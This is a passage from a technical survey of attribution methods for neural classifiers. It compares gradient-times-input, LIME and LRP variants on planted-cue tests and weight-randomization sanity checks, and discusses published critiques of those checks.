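| LIME, 3,000 altered inputs | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

GI found all the single-token cues in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. The gradient norm found nearly all the cues in BERT, but in the LSTM it often found only one token of a pair. A method that did well on a simple cue could also do much worse on a harder one. On the longer film reviews, GI's score for the LSTM dropped from 1.00 to 0.35 when the cue required a second token.

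GI's poor result on BERT may come mainly from the signs of its scores. If the planted token always had the largest absolute score but a random sign, GI would rank it first about half the time, and GI's average over the nine tasks was 0.44. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's finding that GI did much better on RoBERTa when they ignored the signs also fits this explanation. Ranking tokens by absolute GI score in the planted-cue test would show whether it is correct.

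These results show which methods can find a cue, but not whether the sizes of the scores are right. A planted token is also unusually easy to find because it alone determines the label. Real shortcuts can involve several ordinary words. For example, Bastings and colleagues cite BERT classifiers that relied mostly on a rating such as "3 out of 10" when a film review contained one. Their own results come from a single training run per model.

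*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also inserts shortcuts into film reviews and compares integrated gradients, LIME and a method called HTA. It then applies the methods to reviews without inserted shortcuts. In one negative review that ended with "Rating: 4/10", HTA gave its highest score, 0.869, to "10". Nobody inserted that rating as a shortcut, so the score only suggests that the model relied on it. Changing the rating and running the model again would test this.

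Neither comparison includes LRP. Running CP-LRP and AttnLRP on models with planted cues would be more informative than another grammar test, because researchers would know what the models had used. The cue that requires a second token would be especially useful because CP-LRP could miss a token that only directs attention to another.

### Checking whether scores change with the weights

Researchers can also test a method without knowing which tokens matter, by replacing a trained model's weights with random numbers and checking that the attribution scores change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced this test, randomizing either one layer on its own or all the layers cumulatively, starting at the output. If the scores barely change, they can't reflect much of what the model learned.

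Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that several LRP rules for image classifiers failed this check. For one photograph, the heat maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. One of the failing rules passes relevance back only through positive contributions, and they prove that under fairly general conditions this gives the later layers less and less effect on the heat map.

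For example, suppose each layer has two numbers, and each number passes 60% of its relevance to the matching number in the layer below and 40% to the other. If the relevances start at 1 and 0 in the output layer, they become 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and 0.5002 and 0.4998 after five. Starting with 0 and 1 gives almost the same result, so the final scores hardly depend on the output being explained.

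Negative shares can prevent this, but they can also create noise. If the shares are 150% and −50%, relevances of 1 and 0 become 16.5 and −15.5 after five layers. Sixt and colleagues found that in image networks, LRP's scores still converged when the negative part was small, and the heat maps became noisy when it was large.

The proof doesn't cover CP-LRP or AttnLRP on language models. Both use the ε-rule in linear layers, which keeps negative contributions, and Sixt and colleagues exempt the basic form of this rule because it equals GI in ReLU networks. Versions for vision transformers that use the γ-rule, which favors positive contributions, are closer to the rules that fail. Attention rollout may be at greater risk of the same failure, since it multiplies matrices of nonnegative weights across layers.

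### Why a large change can be misleading

Some early evidence against attribution methods came from how researchers processed the scores. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) found that Adebayo and colleagues had ignored the signs of integrated gradients and included pixels that always scored zero because of the chosen baseline. After they corrected for both, the scores from trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

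Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a more general objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A method that outputs random noise gets an excellent result on the randomization check, because its scores for the trained and randomized models have nothing in common. In their image experiments, GI did better than several versions of LRP on this check but clearly worse when they covered the highest-scoring parts of the image. The noise in GI's scores could therefore have improved its result on the check.

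Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay partly the same after randomization. In ResNet-34, an image model with residual connections, randomizing one layer left many of the logits strongly correlated with their original values, because information could bypass that layer. They conclude that the check can show whether scores respond to the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that do respond. Binder helped invent LRP, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the noise problem applies whichever method one prefers.

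*Playing the network backward* finds that relevance can take different routes through trained and randomized image models even when the heat maps look alike. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of how methods such as positive-only LRP can do well on tests that cover parts of an image, yet barely respond when the model's weights are randomized. A good result on such tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a method uses the whole network.

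### Randomized transformers

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, applied the weight-randomization check to a BERT model trained on SST-2 reviews. With images, multiplying the gradients by the input had preserved outlines in the heat maps even when the weights were random. With text, the token scores from integrated gradients changed as soon as the researchers randomized the classification layer, and the typical similarity to the original scores was close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that embeddings have no visible structure like the outlines in an image, and that positive and negative values cancel when summed for each token.

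GI adds up its values in the same way, so it would probably pass the test on text too. But as Binder and colleagues point out, noisy scores would also give a similarity near zero. The experiment shows that the failures on images don't carry over directly to text, but not that the scores for the trained model were faithful.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) asks what explanations can tell us about the data if they achieve fairly high fidelity even on an untrained transformer. An untrained model still computes something, and a faithful method should describe that computation, so high fidelity in this case isn't necessarily a fault in the method. But high fidelity alone can't show that the highlighted words reflect something the model learned.

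CP-LRP shows that a method can pass the randomization check and still give a score of zero to the token that decides the answer. In "Ann red, Bob blue, Bob", randomizing the query and key matrices would change the attention weights, and therefore the scores of the two colors. The final "Bob", which decides the trained model's answer, would score zero both before and after randomization.
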